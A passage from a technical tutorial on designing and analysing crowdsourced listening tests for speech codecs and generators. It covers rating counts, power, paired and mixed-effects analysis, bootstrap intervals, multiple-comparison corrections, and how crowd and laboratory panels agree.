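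Two Cisco studies estimated how many ratings per clip a crowdsourced MUSHRA test needs. In the pilot described earlier, Lechler and Balić arrived at a minimum of six, or about 15 for greater precision. They deliberately used an experimental codec whose quality varied a great deal, assuming that most codecs would need fewer ratings. In the other study, Lechler and colleagues used 40 recordings and found that results became stable at about 15 ratings per clip on Prolific and 25 on Mechanical Turk.

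| Study | Setting | Items | Ratings per clip | Ratings per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wester and colleagues | MOS, paid listeners in booths | Varies | Varies | At least 150 |
| Lechler and Balić | MUSHRA-type, Prolific | 100 | 6 (15 for precision) | 600 (1,500) |
| Lechler and colleagues | MUSHRA, Prolific | 40 | 15 | 600 |
| Lechler and colleagues | MUSHRA, Mechanical Turk | 40 | 25 | 1,000 |

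The recommendations of six and 15 ratings per clip for the same platform both come to 600 ratings per system. This may be a coincidence, as neither study defines "stable" precisely. Six ratings per clip may still be too few for a smaller test, since ten items would give only 60 ratings per system. The higher figure for Mechanical Turk may not reflect the platform alone either, because Lechler and colleagues filtered raters by language and hearing on Prolific but not on Mechanical Turk.

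To compare systems, it is usually better to collect a few ratings on each of many items than many ratings on each of a few. Sosa Welford and Pepino collected only one rating for most of their 4,326 clips. Finding out which particular clips are bad takes many ratings of each clip.

No fixed number suits every test, because small differences take more ratings to detect. Deichler and colleagues had about 470 ratings per source from 62 raters. They could easily tell the human motion (3.58) from the generators, but the generators' scores of 3.11 and 2.95 were too close to separate. ITU suggests a power analysis, a calculation of how many people a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. When every rater scores both systems, a common approximation is

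$$N \approx 7.85 \left(\frac{s}{D}\right)^2$$

where $D$ is the smallest difference worth detecting and $s$ is the standard deviation of the raters' individual differences between the two systems. With $N$ raters, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size $D$ at the usual 5% significance level. If $s$ is 15 points, it takes about 18 raters to detect a difference of 10 points and about 71 to detect one of 5. A small pilot can supply a rough value for $s$. The formula treats the items as given, so it doesn't tell a laboratory how many sentences it needs.

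ITU's standard lets a laboratory analyse scores as they arrive and stop once the results are significant enough. Wester and colleagues recommend deciding the number of listeners beforehand, which is safer. If two systems are equally good and the laboratory checks for a difference after each of five equal batches of raters, stopping at the first significant result, its chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist is about 14% instead of 5%. Checking early whether enough raters are passing the screening doesn't increase this risk.

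The ITU estimates that data from 20 listeners are often enough when conditions are tightly controlled, and that more may be needed when they are not. It adds that a result strictly holds only for the people who took part, so a larger panel also makes it more plausible that the result holds for others.

### An invented test

Suppose a laboratory wants to compare four speech generators on Prolific. Each page has six sliders, one for each system, one for the hidden reference and one for an anchor. The laboratory picks 40 sentences, fixes the voices and seeds, and makes one clip per system per sentence, which gives 160 generated clips plus the 40 reference recordings and their 40 anchors.

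At 15 raters per sentence, the test needs 40 × 15 = 600 pages and produces 3,600 scores, 600 for each system. If each rater judges eight pages, or 48 clips, the test needs 75 raters. If the laboratory expects to exclude 10% of raters afterwards, it has to recruit 84 (75 / 0.9, rounded up).

The power formula gave 71 raters for a difference of 5 points, so with 75 the laboratory can hope to detect a difference of that size if the standard deviation of its raters' differences is about 15 points. It is unlikely to separate systems that are 2 points apart.

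It is better to draw a different eight sentences for each rater, keeping count so that every sentence still gets 15 ratings, than to make five fixed sets of eight and give each set to 15 people. Fixed sets are simpler, but if one set gets harsh raters, its sentences will look harder than they are. Afterwards the laboratory can recompute the scores from smaller random sets of raters and sentences, as the researchers did with the Hindi and Tamil ratings, to see whether the order of the systems depends on a few raters or sentences.

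If a session takes 20 minutes, including the hearing check and the practice page, 84 sessions at the $8.50 an hour that Lechler and Balić paid cost $238. Platform fees and pay for people who fail the qualification stage are extra. The laboratory should also budget for a few more raters. Even if 10% is the right long-run exclusion rate, it will by chance exclude more than nine of the 84 about one time in three, leaving fewer than 75. It can then recruit the last raters in a second wave and give them the sentences that are short of ratings, provided it set the target of 15 before it saw any results.

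## Analysing the scores

Very different sets of ratings can have the same mean, so ITU's MUSHRA standard starts the analysis with plots of the raw scores.

### Plots, medians and means

A histogram shows how many raters gave each score. A box plot marks the median, which is the middle score when the scores are sorted, and draws a box around the middle half of the scores. The standard requires the test report to give each system's median and interquartile range. The report may also give means and confidence intervals if the plots show that these describe the scores fairly.

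Stray scores have little effect on the median. If nine raters give a clip 80 and a tenth drops the slider to 0 by mistake, the median is still 80 but the mean falls to 72. The ITU recommends the interquartile range as a measure of confidence in the median, but this is misleading because the range describes how much raters disagree. If a laboratory recruits four times as many people, the range stays about the same, although the median is much more certain.

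Averages of either kind fail when raters fall into two camps. Imagine a codec that sounds clear but changes the speaker's voice. Half the raters give it about 80 for clarity and the other half about 40 for the wrong voice, so the mean of 60 describes nobody's opinion. ITU provides a coefficient for spotting such cases:

$$b = \frac{g^2 + 1}{k + \dfrac{3(n-1)^2}{(n-2)(n-3)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of scores, $g$ is their skewness (how lopsided they are) and $k$ is their excess kurtosis (how heavy their tails are compared with a bell curve). With many scores, a bell curve gives a $b$ of 1/3, a flat distribution gives 5/9 and two equal spikes give 1. The ITU treats values above 5/9 as a sign of more than one peak and advises analysing such data separately.

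The coefficient also rises when scores are lopsided. If most raters give the hidden reference 100 and a few scatter between 60 and 100, $b$ can exceed 0.9 even though the scores have only one peak, so the analyst also has to look at the histogram.

### Comparing clips from the same page

Some raters use the top half of the slider and others the bottom half. This hardly matters if the analyst subtracts one system's score from another's on the same page before averaging, as in this invented example:

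| Rater | System A | System B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 78 | 7 |
| 2 | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| 3 | 74 | 65 | 9 |
| 4 | 48 | 40 | 8 |
| 5 | 90 | 84 | 6 |

All five raters prefer A, by 7 points on average. The standard error of this mean difference, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is 0.7 points. If separate groups of five had rated A and B, the same ten scores would give a standard error of 11.1 points, and the 7-point gap would look like chance.

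For the same reason, readers can't judge a difference by checking whether two systems' confidence intervals overlap. In the LILAC test, Yi and colleagues estimated a mean of 51.4 for LILAC (interval 45.8 to 57.0) and 59.9 for SNAC (54.2 to 65.5). These intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference, 2.7 to 14.3 points in SNAC's favour, excludes zero. Yasuda and Toda (2023), in *Analysis of mean opinion scores in subjective evaluation of synthetic speech*, advise ranking two systems only if their means differ by at least twice the margin of error. That is too strict even for separate groups of raters, where about 1.4 times is enough if the margins are equal.

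The paired t-test checks whether the mean of the differences is further from zero than chance would explain. It assumes that this mean varies roughly as a bell curve, but a few extreme differences can break this assumption in a small test. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and compares the rank totals of the positive and negative differences. Suppose the differences on six pages are +12, +9, +7, +5, −2 and −40, the last caused by a slip of the slider. Their mean is −1.5, which favours the second system. The ranks of the positive differences add up to 14 and those of the negative ones to 7, which favours the first.

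Jonell and colleagues prefer the Wilcoxon test for their video sliders because it does not assume a normal distribution, though the two tests disagreed on only one of 28 contrasts in their data. The Wilcoxon test does assume that the differences are symmetric about their median. If they are badly skewed, the sign test, which counts only which system scored higher on each page, is safer.

The ITU standard also describes a permutation test. The analyst pools two systems' scores, splits them at random into two groups 10,000 times, and counts how often the groups' medians differ by more than the real ones did. Shuffling scores individually ignores which ones came from the same page, so the test loses the benefit of pairing. A paired version instead picks raters at random and swaps the two systems' labels on all of their pages.

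### Raters and items are both samples

The t-test and the Wilcoxon test assume that each difference is a separate piece of evidence, but listening tests rarely supply that. A rater who dislikes breathy voices will mark down a breathy system on all eight of their pages. A sentence with an awkward name may trip up one generator for all 15 people who hear it. A simple model of the difference that rater $r$ gives two systems on item $i$ is

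$$d_{ri} = D + a_r + b_i + e_{ri}$$

where $D$ is the true average difference, $a_r$ is how much more this rater favours the first system than most people do, $b_i$ is how much more this item favours it, and $e_{ri}$ is everything else, including momentary carelessness. A rater's general harshness is absent because the subtraction has removed it.

If $R$ raters and $I$ items share $N$ such differences evenly, the variance of the average difference (the square of its standard error) is

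$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{N}$$

where the three $\sigma$s are the standard deviations of $a$, $b$ and $e$. More ratings shrink only the last term. The other two depend on how many different people and different items the test included.

The invented test of four speech generators has 75 raters, 40 sentences and 600 ratings per system. If the three standard deviations are 6, 8 and 15 points, the variance is

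$$\frac{36}{75} + \frac{64}{40} + \frac{225}{600} = 0.48 + 1.6 + 0.375 = 2.455$$

The standard error is the square root of the variance of the mean difference, 1.57 points, so the 95% margin is ±3.1 points (1.96 × 1.57). An analyst who treats all 600 differences as independent would divide the total variance, 325, by 600, get a margin of ±1.4 points, and report a 2-point lead as significant when it could easily be chance.

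| Design | Raters | Sentences | Ratings per system | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 75 | 40 | 600 | ±3.1 |
| Twice the raters | 150 | 40 | 1,200 | ±2.8 |
| Twice the sentences | 75 | 80 | 600 | ±2.5 |

Doubling the number of raters doubles the bill but narrows the margin by only a tenth, whereas doubling the number of sentences narrows it by almost a fifth. The laboratory doesn't have to pay for more ratings when it adds the sentences, only for another 40 recordings and the clips to go with them. With the original 40 sentences, the margin would not fall below ±2.5 even with an unlimited number of raters.

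The laboratory can leave out the item term if it cares only about these 40 sentences, for example because a railway will play exactly these announcements. The margin is then ±1.8. But most laboratories want to say which generator is better on text in general, which requires treating the sentences as a sample, like the raters.

Whether a difference is significant can depend on whether the analysis generalises only to other listeners or also to other trials. *How Close to the Theme?* (2026) tested a label that tells a game-music generator how similar its output should be to a given theme. The 20 listeners scored clips made with the high-similarity label 2.9 points higher. This difference was significant when the analysis held the 30 trials fixed and generalised only to other listeners. When the analysis also generalised to other trials, the interval ran from −2.0 to +7.7, which includes zero.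 With so few listeners and trials, a difference had to be about 7 points or more for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Getting the margin from the data

The standard deviations in the invented test are assumed. A real analysis has to estimate them, or bypass them with a method that accounts for who gave each rating and on which item.

*Clustered standard errors* allow for correlation among ratings from the same rater. Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023), in *MOS vs. AB*, tested whether they give more accurate margins of error by rerunning 113 crowdsourced speech tests at Google, each with about 1,000 clips and one rating per clip. The usual formula, which assumes independent ratings, predicted that the two runs' MOS would differ by 0.024 points on average. They actually differed by 0.068, so the formula understated the error by a factor of 2.83. Methods that clustered ratings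 by rater predicted 0.068 or 0.069. In comparison tests, where raters scored the difference between two clips, the usual formula understated the error by a factor of 1.67.

An error 2.83 times larger means that about 1,000 ratings carried as much information as roughly 125 independent ones. The ratio between those two numbers is the design effect. A common formula for it is

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of ratings each rater gives and $\rho$ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between raters. With 20 ratings each and a $\rho$ of 0.35, the design effect is 7.65.

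Camp and colleagues tested whether clustering widens margins of error automatically. They kept the number and size of the clusters but filled them with ratings from randomly chosen raters, and the margins shrank back to almost the usual size. The extra error therefore came from real habits of individual raters.

The factor of 2.83 doesn't carry over to MUSHRA. Each of these MOS tests contained one system, so a panel of harsh raters lowered its whole score. In MUSHRA, the same raters score every system on a page, so their harshness affects all the systems alike. Camp and colleagues collected one rating per clip, so they didn't have to account for several people judging the same item. But in the invented test, 15 people judge each sentence, and clustering by rater alone would understate the margin of error, giving ±1.9 points instead of ±3.1.

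The ITU mainly recommends repeated-measures analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether the systems differ, whether the items differ, and whether the difference between systems depends on the item. In the ITU's example, a codec may match the original on a heavily compressed pop song, whose own distortion hides the codec's, but fall short on a recording of a concert grand piano. Its results generalise to other listeners but not to other items, and every listener must rate every system on every item. A crowdsourced test in which each rater judges eight of 40 sentences doesn't meet that condition.

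#### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model handles incomplete data and estimates all the sources of variation at once. It treats the systems as fixed effects, whose values the laboratory wants to know, and the raters and items as random effects, drawn from larger populations. The software estimates how much each population varies and uses those estimates to set the margins of error.

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) replaced a simple paired test with such a model to analyse 660 ratings on a five-point scale. The variance between prompts was 0.247 and the variance between raters 0.281, so the difficulty of the audio request affected scores about as much as the harshness of the rater. The new version of the system scored 0.115 points higher, with an interval from −0.020 to 0.250.

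These two variances are *random intercepts*, which let each rater's or item's overall level move up or down but keep the gap between systems fixed. The terms $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ in the formula describe variation in that gap. Modelling it requires *random slopes*, which give each rater and item its own gap. A model of raw scores with only random intercepts can produce margins that are far too narrow.

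This probably happened in the LILAC test. Yi and colleagues fitted a model with intercepts for the 40 listeners and nine clips, and compared LILAC with four rivals they had named in advance. They calculated intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates error by repeating the analysis on simulated or resampled data, and refitted the model 2,000 times.

| Rival | LILAC's lead | Bootstrap interval | p-value from the model |
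|---|---|---|---|
| DualCodec | −23.4 | −32.2 to −15.6 | Below 0.000000001 |
| SNAC | −8.5 | −14.3 to −2.7 | 0.0000007 |
| WavTokenizer | −8.2 | −21.8 to +5.0 | 0.000001 |
| FocalCodec | +2.9 | −3.3 to +9.0 | 0.077 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the systems were really equal. For WavTokenizer, the model gives a p-value of about one in a million, but the bootstrap interval includes zero. Yi and colleagues note that the two procedures are built differently and that their bootstrap is deliberately cautious. In a check, its intervals contained the true value 99% of the time instead of 95%. Even if the WavTokenizer interval were narrowed to correct for this, it would still include zero.

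The p-values imply that the model gave each of the last three comparisons the same standard error, about 1.6 points. An intercept-only model always does this when every listener rates everything, because it assumes that the gap between two systems is the same for every clip and listener. The bootstrap interval for WavTokenizer is more than twice as wide as SNAC's, which suggests that WavTokenizer's lead varied much more, possibly because its training data came from the same family of recordings as three of the nine clips. The bootstrap is more reliable here, and the evidence that WavTokenizer beats LILAC on speech in general is weak.

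Random slopes are not always practical. *Absolute Quality Ratings of Speech Enhancement Systems by Listeners of Different Ages* (2026) tried to give every listener a separate slope for every system, but the fit was singular, which usually means that the data contain too little information to estimate so many variances. The researchers used random intercepts instead. Other options are to estimate one variance shared by all the slopes or to use a bootstrap that needs no model.

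#### The two-way bootstrap

A two-way bootstrap simulates running the test again with new people and new sentences. For the invented test, the analyst draws 75 raters at random from the original 75, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst draws 40 sentences in the same way. The analyst then keeps the ratings that the drawn raters gave the drawn sentences, counting repeats, and recalculates the average difference. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

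A bootstrap needs to resample whole raters and whole sentences. ITU's standard suggests "a common bootstrapping algorithm" for confidence intervals, but a version that resamples single ratings assumes they are independent, as the ordinary formula does. In the Google tests, both predicted the same 0.024. The two-way version, which resamples raters and sentences, tends to give intervals that are too wide because it counts one-off noise more than once. Yi and colleagues ran it as an extra check, and all four differences kept their direction. With only nine clips, though, no method can show much about how the codecs would perform on others.

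A pilot can supply rough estimates of the variances before the main test. The tutorial *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* explains how to convert these to shares of the total variance and enter them in an online calculator, which returns the number of participants and items needed.

All these intervals describe error visible within one test. Finkelstein, Camp and Clark (2023) point out in *Importance of Human Factors in Text-To-Speech Evaluations* that the standard interval leaves out variation from how a test's raters are picked and from individual raters changing their behaviour over time.

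### Many comparisons

A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equal systems. Comparing five systems in pairs takes 10 tests, which by ITU's calculation raises the chance of at least one false finding to $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

Bonferroni's correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so each of 10 pairs needs a p-value below 0.005. Holm's method is never less powerful than Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.005, the next smallest with 0.05 / 9, and so on, stopping at the first that is not below its threshold. Hochberg's method, which ITU recommends, starts with the largest p-value. If that is below 0.05, every difference is significant. Otherwise, the method compares the second largest with 0.025, the third with 0.0167, and so on. Once a p-value is below its threshold, that difference and all those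 with smaller p-values are significant.

If three comparisons have p-values of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, none is significant under the Bonferroni or Holm correction, because the smallest p-value is above 0.0167 (0.05/3). All three are significant under Hochberg's method, but it assumes that the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction.

Making fewer comparisons helps. A laboratory with a new codec usually cares more about how it compares with each rival than about how the rivals compare with one another. Yi and colleagues tested five codecs, which form 10 pairs, but declared only four comparisons before collecting data. Ranking many systems requires comparing every pair. Jonell and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of eight video conditions, and between 23 and 26 were still significant after Holm's correction, depending on the question.

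The ITU prefers to begin with a single ANOVA to test whether the systems differ at all. This test can be significant even when no pairwise comparison meets its corrected significance threshold. The laboratory may then report that the systems differ, but not which ones.

Girard and colleagues controlled the false discovery rate in their customer-service tests, which is a looser correction. It limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones, whereas the Holm and Hochberg corrections limit the chance of even one. If a study controls this rate at 5% and reports 20 significant differences, about one of them may be false. That is reasonable when researchers are searching for features of speech that might matter, but a company announcing that its voice beats a named rival should use one of the stricter corrections.

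### Averaging five labels

Calculating a MOS treats the step from "fair" to "good" as equal to the step from "good" to "excellent". Critics argue that the labels only rank quality, so researchers should not average them or run t-tests on them.

Averaging MOS ratings assumes that the labels are equally spaced, and this assumption can decide which system scores higher. Suppose every rater calls system X "good" (4), while 60% call system Y "excellent" (5) and 40% call it "fair" (3). X averages 4.0 and Y averages 4.2. But if raters consider "good" nearly as high as "excellent", so that its value is really 4.5, X scores higher, by 4.5 to 4.2.

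Camp and colleagues defend averaging. They cite statisticians who dispute the critics' argument, and studies in which standard methods gave sound results even though the data violated their assumptions. They also value confidence intervals, which the ITU recommends for MOS and the strict view would rule out. But robustness in those studies means that the tests seldom give false positives, not that the labels are evenly spaced.

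An analyst can check whether the spacing matters by computing each system's share of ratings at "excellent", at "good" or better, and so on down the scale. If one system is ahead or level at every step, it has the higher mean whatever the spacing. In the example, Y leads on "excellent" (60% to 0%) but X leads on "good" or better (100% to 60%), so which system has the higher mean depends on the numbers assigned to the labels.

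Ordinal models avoid assigning numbers. They assume that a rater has a continuous impression of quality and picks a label according to which thresholds the impression passes. In the most common version, the probability that a clip gets label $k$ or lower is

$$P(y \le k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\tau_k - \eta)}}$$

where $\eta$ is the clip's quality and $\tau_k$ is the threshold above label $k$. The software estimates the thresholds from the data, so the gaps between them can be unequal. Raters and items can enter as random effects, as before.

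The basic ordinal model also describes system Y badly, because it gives each system one strength that moves all its ratings up or down together, whereas Y divides its audience. The model's results are in units that few readers can picture. For most tests, it is sensible to report the mean with an interval that allows for raters and items, then fit an ordinal model as a check and report whether this changes the order of the systems. Ignoring the dependence between ratings made the Google margins wrong by a factor of nearly three, which is probably a worse mistake than averaging labels.

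Yasuda and Toda calculate that a five-point MOS needs about 1,000 ratings for a margin of ±0.1, and about 120 for ±0.3. They assume that raters use only the two ends of the scale, which implies a standard deviation of 1.6. With a more typical standard deviation of 1, about 380 ratings would be enough for ±0.1. They also treat every rating as independent, which makes their estimates optimistic.

MUSHRA's 100-point sliders make averaging easier to justify, but scores can't go past either end of the scale. The speech enhancement study tested whether this limit affected its results by mathematically stretching the ends of the scale and repeating the analysis. Every significance decision stayed the same.

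### Turning choices into strengths

Raw win rates from paired choices mislead when some systems face weaker opponents. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each system a strength $\theta$, so that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B}}$$

Equal strengths give 50%. Only the gap between two strengths matters, so the analyst can set one system's strength to zero.

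Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 choices and B beats C in 70 of 100. With C's strength set to 0, B's is $\ln(70/30)$, or 0.85, and A's is $0.85 + \ln(60/40)$, or 1.25. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that A will beat C 78% of the time, even though no rater has compared them. If raters do compare them, the software finds the strengths that best fit all three results.

The prediction assumes that the systems can be ranked on a single scale from worst to best. If A won only 55 of 100 choices against C, no set of strengths would fit well. Raters might be choosing between A and B by clarity but between A and C by warmth, and a single ranking would hide that. The basic model also doesn't allow for ties, which analysts often count as half a win for each side.

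Repeated choices by one rater are no more independent than repeated scores. Girard and colleagues therefore fitted the Bradley–Terry model as a mixed-effects model. When listener $\ell$ hears clip $a$ and then clip $b$, the log-odds of choosing $a$ (the logarithm of the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it) are

$$\alpha_0 + \alpha_\ell + \eta_a - \eta_b$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the general tendency to favour whichever clip comes first, and $\alpha_\ell$ is this listener's own version of it. Each clip's strength $\eta$ is the sum of terms for the system's strength, the voice, the particular clip, and this listener's liking for the system. The last term is a random slope for listeners. The voice and clip terms keep a voice or reading that happens to do well from making its system look better than it is.

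The published percentages are each system's chance of beating an average one, and they can be converted to odds. Rime's 68% for human-likeness is odds of 2.1 to 1, and Google's 33% is odds of 0.49 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of 4.3 to 1, so the model implies that a typical listener would choose a typical Rime voice over a typical Google voice about 81% of the time.

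## Whether crowd results repeat and match the laboratory

A margin of error estimates how far a score would move if the laboratory ran its test again with new raters. Several teams have checked such estimates by rerunning whole tests. Others have had online raters score the same clips as a laboratory panel. These studies address three questions: whether raters agree with one another, whether a repeated test gives the same averages, and whether a crowd's averages match a laboratory panel's.

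### Agreement between raters and agreement between averages

Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement between raters, is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. The conventional threshold is 0.667, and alpha in listening tests is often well below it. For *ParsVoice* (2025), a collection of Persian recordings for training speech generators, 22 volunteers rated generated clips on five-point scales. Alpha was 0.42 for naturalness, 0.37 for how well the speech matched the text, and 0.15 for how much it resembled the intended speaker.

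Averages are steadier than single ratings because the raters' quirks partly cancel out. If $r_1$ is the reliability of one rater's scores, the reliability of an average over $k$ raters is

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

and this is also the correlation to expect between the averages of two such panels. Each Persian clip had a median of seven ratings. Putting 0.42 and seven into the formula gives 0.83 for naturalness, close to the 0.82 that *ParsVoice* reports from a fuller statistical model. So individual raters disagreed a good deal, yet a second panel of seven would probably put the clips in much the same order. For resemblance to the speaker, the reported figure is only 0.59, and by the formula it would take about 24 raters per clip to reach 0.8.

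Low agreement can have causes other than careless raters. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), untrained listeners rated how strongly generated music suggested different tastes. Agreement (alpha) was 0.19 in Argentina, 0.17 in Japan and 0.10 in Italy. The Italian figure was lowest mainly because listeners there gave the "bitter" music almost the same rating on all four taste scales, so there was little difference between the scales for them to agree on.

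Repeated tests can share the same bias, so researchers also need an outside standard, usually laboratory results. Naderi, Hoßfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the Number of Votes on the Reliability and Validity*, use laboratory scores as a "gold standard" but note that laboratory listening is artificial, since most people hear speech on ordinary equipment in imperfect surroundings. A mismatch with the laboratory therefore doesn't prove that crowd ratings are wrong about what customers will hear.

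### P.808 speech tests

Naderi and colleagues asked online workers to rate three sets of degraded speech under P.808. Laboratories had already rated the same sets under P.800. Each set contained 48 to 72 kinds of degradation, such as coding at a low data rate. The error in the table is the root mean square difference between the crowd's MOS and the laboratory's, in points on the five-point scale.

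| Platform and language | Ratings per degradation | Rank correlation with laboratory | Error | Error after a straight-line correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, British English | 217 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Clickworker, German | 102 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Microworkers, American English | 113 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The Mechanical Turk workers ranked the degradations almost exactly as the laboratory did, but their scores were off by half a point. A straight-line correction removed most of that error. However, fitting the line requires laboratory scores for at least a few anchor conditions, which a team that runs only a crowdsourced test usually doesn't have.

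In the other two tests the correction hardly helped. Judging by the panels' confidence intervals, chance would produce an error of only about 0.1 if every rating were independent, so most of the 0.32 error is probably a real difference between the crowd and the laboratory on particular degradations.

The Mechanical Turk test had the strictest screening, with a hearing test and a check of the room, while the Microworkers test relied on what workers said about their hearing and surroundings. The extra ratings don't explain the better match, because the curve that Naderi and colleagues fitted to smaller samples still gives 0.97 at 100 ratings. But the tests differed in platform, language and type of damage, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of screening. In all three tests, the match with the laboratory improved little beyond 60 to 100 ratings per degradation.

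*An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation* also compares crowd and laboratory ratings, for 50 degradations of English telephone speech. The researchers drew 96 crowd ratings per degradation, the same number as the laboratory had, and repeated the draw ten times. The average correlation was 0.95 and the error 0.24.

The same study's five-day repeat compared four noise-removal programs with the untreated noisy speech. Scores moved up or down together from day to day, which limited agreement between runs to 0.72 out of 1. When the researchers subtracted the noisy speech's score from each program's, agreement rose to 0.91. The best program beat the untreated speech by 0.42 to 0.52 points every day, and the weakest by 0.11 to 0.17. The middle two were never more than 0.03 points apart. Each led on two days, and they tied on one.

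### MUSHRA tests

Cartwright, Pardo and colleagues (2016), in *Fast and easy crowdsourced perceptual audio evaluation*, compared a MUSHRA test on Mechanical Turk with an earlier laboratory test. Both tests rated programs that extract one sound, such as a voice, from a mixed recording. In the laboratory, twenty experts had each rated ten recordings on four aspects of quality. Online, 530 mostly inexperienced people completed an average of 3.3 similar test pages each, and together they finished in 8.2 hours.

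The online participants had to count tones to show that they could hear from 55 to 10,000 Hz, and 336 of the 530 passed. Cartwright and colleagues also used the tones to estimate how well each person heard different frequencies on their own equipment. They gave a rating more weight if the clip's sound lay mostly in a range that the person heard well.

The crowd and laboratory scores were comparable. The 95% confidence intervals were on average 17.5 points wide online and 17.1 in the laboratory, so the crowd's scores were hardly noisier. The measure of agreement between the two sets of scores used only the four systems and left out the reference and anchors, which makes the comparison stricter. But intervals that wide can't separate two similar systems on a single recording, whichever panel rates them.

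Lechler and colleagues at Cisco ran the closest test of current practice. They tested four codecs, of which Cisco's own codec and EnCodec are neural and Opus and EVS are traditional. In-house experts with wired headphones rated 40 recordings in a quiet room. Raters on Prolific and Mechanical Turk then took the adapted test described earlier, and both crowd tests were repeated several months later. The researchers compared the panels' average scores for each clip.

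| Panels compared | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and Prolific (both runs) | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Experts and Mechanical Turk (first run) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Experts and Mechanical Turk (second run) | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| The two Prolific runs | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| The two Mechanical Turk runs | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Every panel put the codecs in the same order. Prolific's average scores were also close to the experts', but Mechanical Turk's bunched near the top of the scale and differed most from the experts' on mid-quality codecs. Mechanical Turk results were as repeatable as Prolific's but matched the experts' less well, so their error was consistent and rerunning the test on that platform would not have exposed it. Looser recruitment filters on Mechanical Turk may explain part of the difference between platforms.

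The expert panel was small, with four to six ratings per clip. Random error in either panel lowers the correlation between them:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two panels' averages. The experts' noise therefore can't have produced the 0.95, and the true agreement with Prolific may be higher. Nor does it excuse Mechanical Turk. With the Prolific runs repeating at 0.98, the experts' reliability must have been at least 0.92 for a correlation of 0.95 to be possible. Mechanical Turk raters who judged exactly like the experts would then have reached about 0.95 too, and they reached 0.90.

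The small panel is a bigger problem for the claim about absolute scores. If the same few people rated every clip, the experts' score for a codec reflects their individual habits. The experts also worked for the company whose codec was in the test and may have known its sound.

### Why correlations come out high

A correlation between two panels' scores mostly reflects how well they agree about large differences. Suppose both panels give the hidden reference 95 and the anchor 20. The first panel gives four codecs 55, 60, 65 and 70, and the second gives the same codecs 70, 65, 60 and 55. The panels rank the codecs in opposite orders, yet the correlation across all six clips is 0.92. Lechler and colleagues do not say whether their figures include the reference and the anchor. Their panels ranked the codecs in the same order, but the codecs differed widely in quality, which made agreement easier.

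In a more demanding check, Google reran speech tests, and Camp and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the original and repeated MOS. But developers usually want to know the difference between two systems. For pairs that Google had compared, which tended to be similar in quality, the original and repeated differences had a correlation of 0.84 and a rank correlation of only 0.60. When the researchers paired systems at random, which made the gaps larger, these figures rose to 0.95 and 0.89. Direct choices between two clips repeated better than differences between separate MOS tests, with a correlation of 0.98 and a rank correlation of 0.81.

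The best systems are the hardest to rank consistently. In the study of range-equalising bias, Cooper and Yamagishi compared the scores of the top 11 systems in each new test with their scores in the original test of 187. The correlation was 0.85 when the new test included 93 systems and 0.42 when it included only those 11. All the changes in rank involved systems that the original test had not separated.

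There is less evidence for speech generators than for codecs. In the Amazon study by Merritt and colleagues, the neural generator led the fragment-joining one by 3.2 points in the first group of home listeners and 3.7 in the second, which is encouraging. However, each group gave every system 2,000 ratings, and the study had no trained panel for comparison. For video, HEMVIP's sliders reproduced most conclusions of an earlier paired test, but the agreement is between two rating formats, not between a crowd and trained viewers.

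*Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS* gives reasons for caution. The researchers had different panels rate the same 200 clips for naturalness, with nine ratings per clip.

| System | Mechanical Turk, US | Prolific, US | University students |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSpeech 2 | 3.73 | 2.81 | 3.08 |
| Tacotron 2 | 3.73 | 3.02 | 3.18 |
| VITS | 3.79 | 3.12 | 3.46 |
| Human recordings | 3.87 | 4.12 | 3.76 |

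Mechanical Turk workers rated VITS nearly as natural as a human voice, while Prolific workers rated it a full point below the human voice. The researchers also played ten pairs of clips, each with one human and one generated voice, to 90 Mechanical Turk workers with good records. More than half of them showed no consistent preference for the human voice.

Another nine Americans on Prolific, all native English speakers, rated the same clips under the same instructions and scored Tacotron 2 (3.23) above VITS (3.14), reversing the first panel's order. In both panels the gap was about 0.1, within the margins of error. Because each panel's 1,800 ratings came from only nine people, the true margins are probably wider than the published ones.

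### Who the raters are

In that study, ratings differed most by where the raters lived. British workers on Mechanical Turk gave FastSpeech 2 an average of 2.64, while Americans gave it 3.73 and Indians 3.58. The British scores for VITS and the human recordings differed by half a point, and the Indian scores were almost the same. Accent may be one reason, but the researchers also suggest that headphones or tolerance of odd speech could differ between countries. In the music study, Japanese listeners tended to give high ratings but avoided the extremes, while the Argentines and Italians gave lower and more extreme ones.

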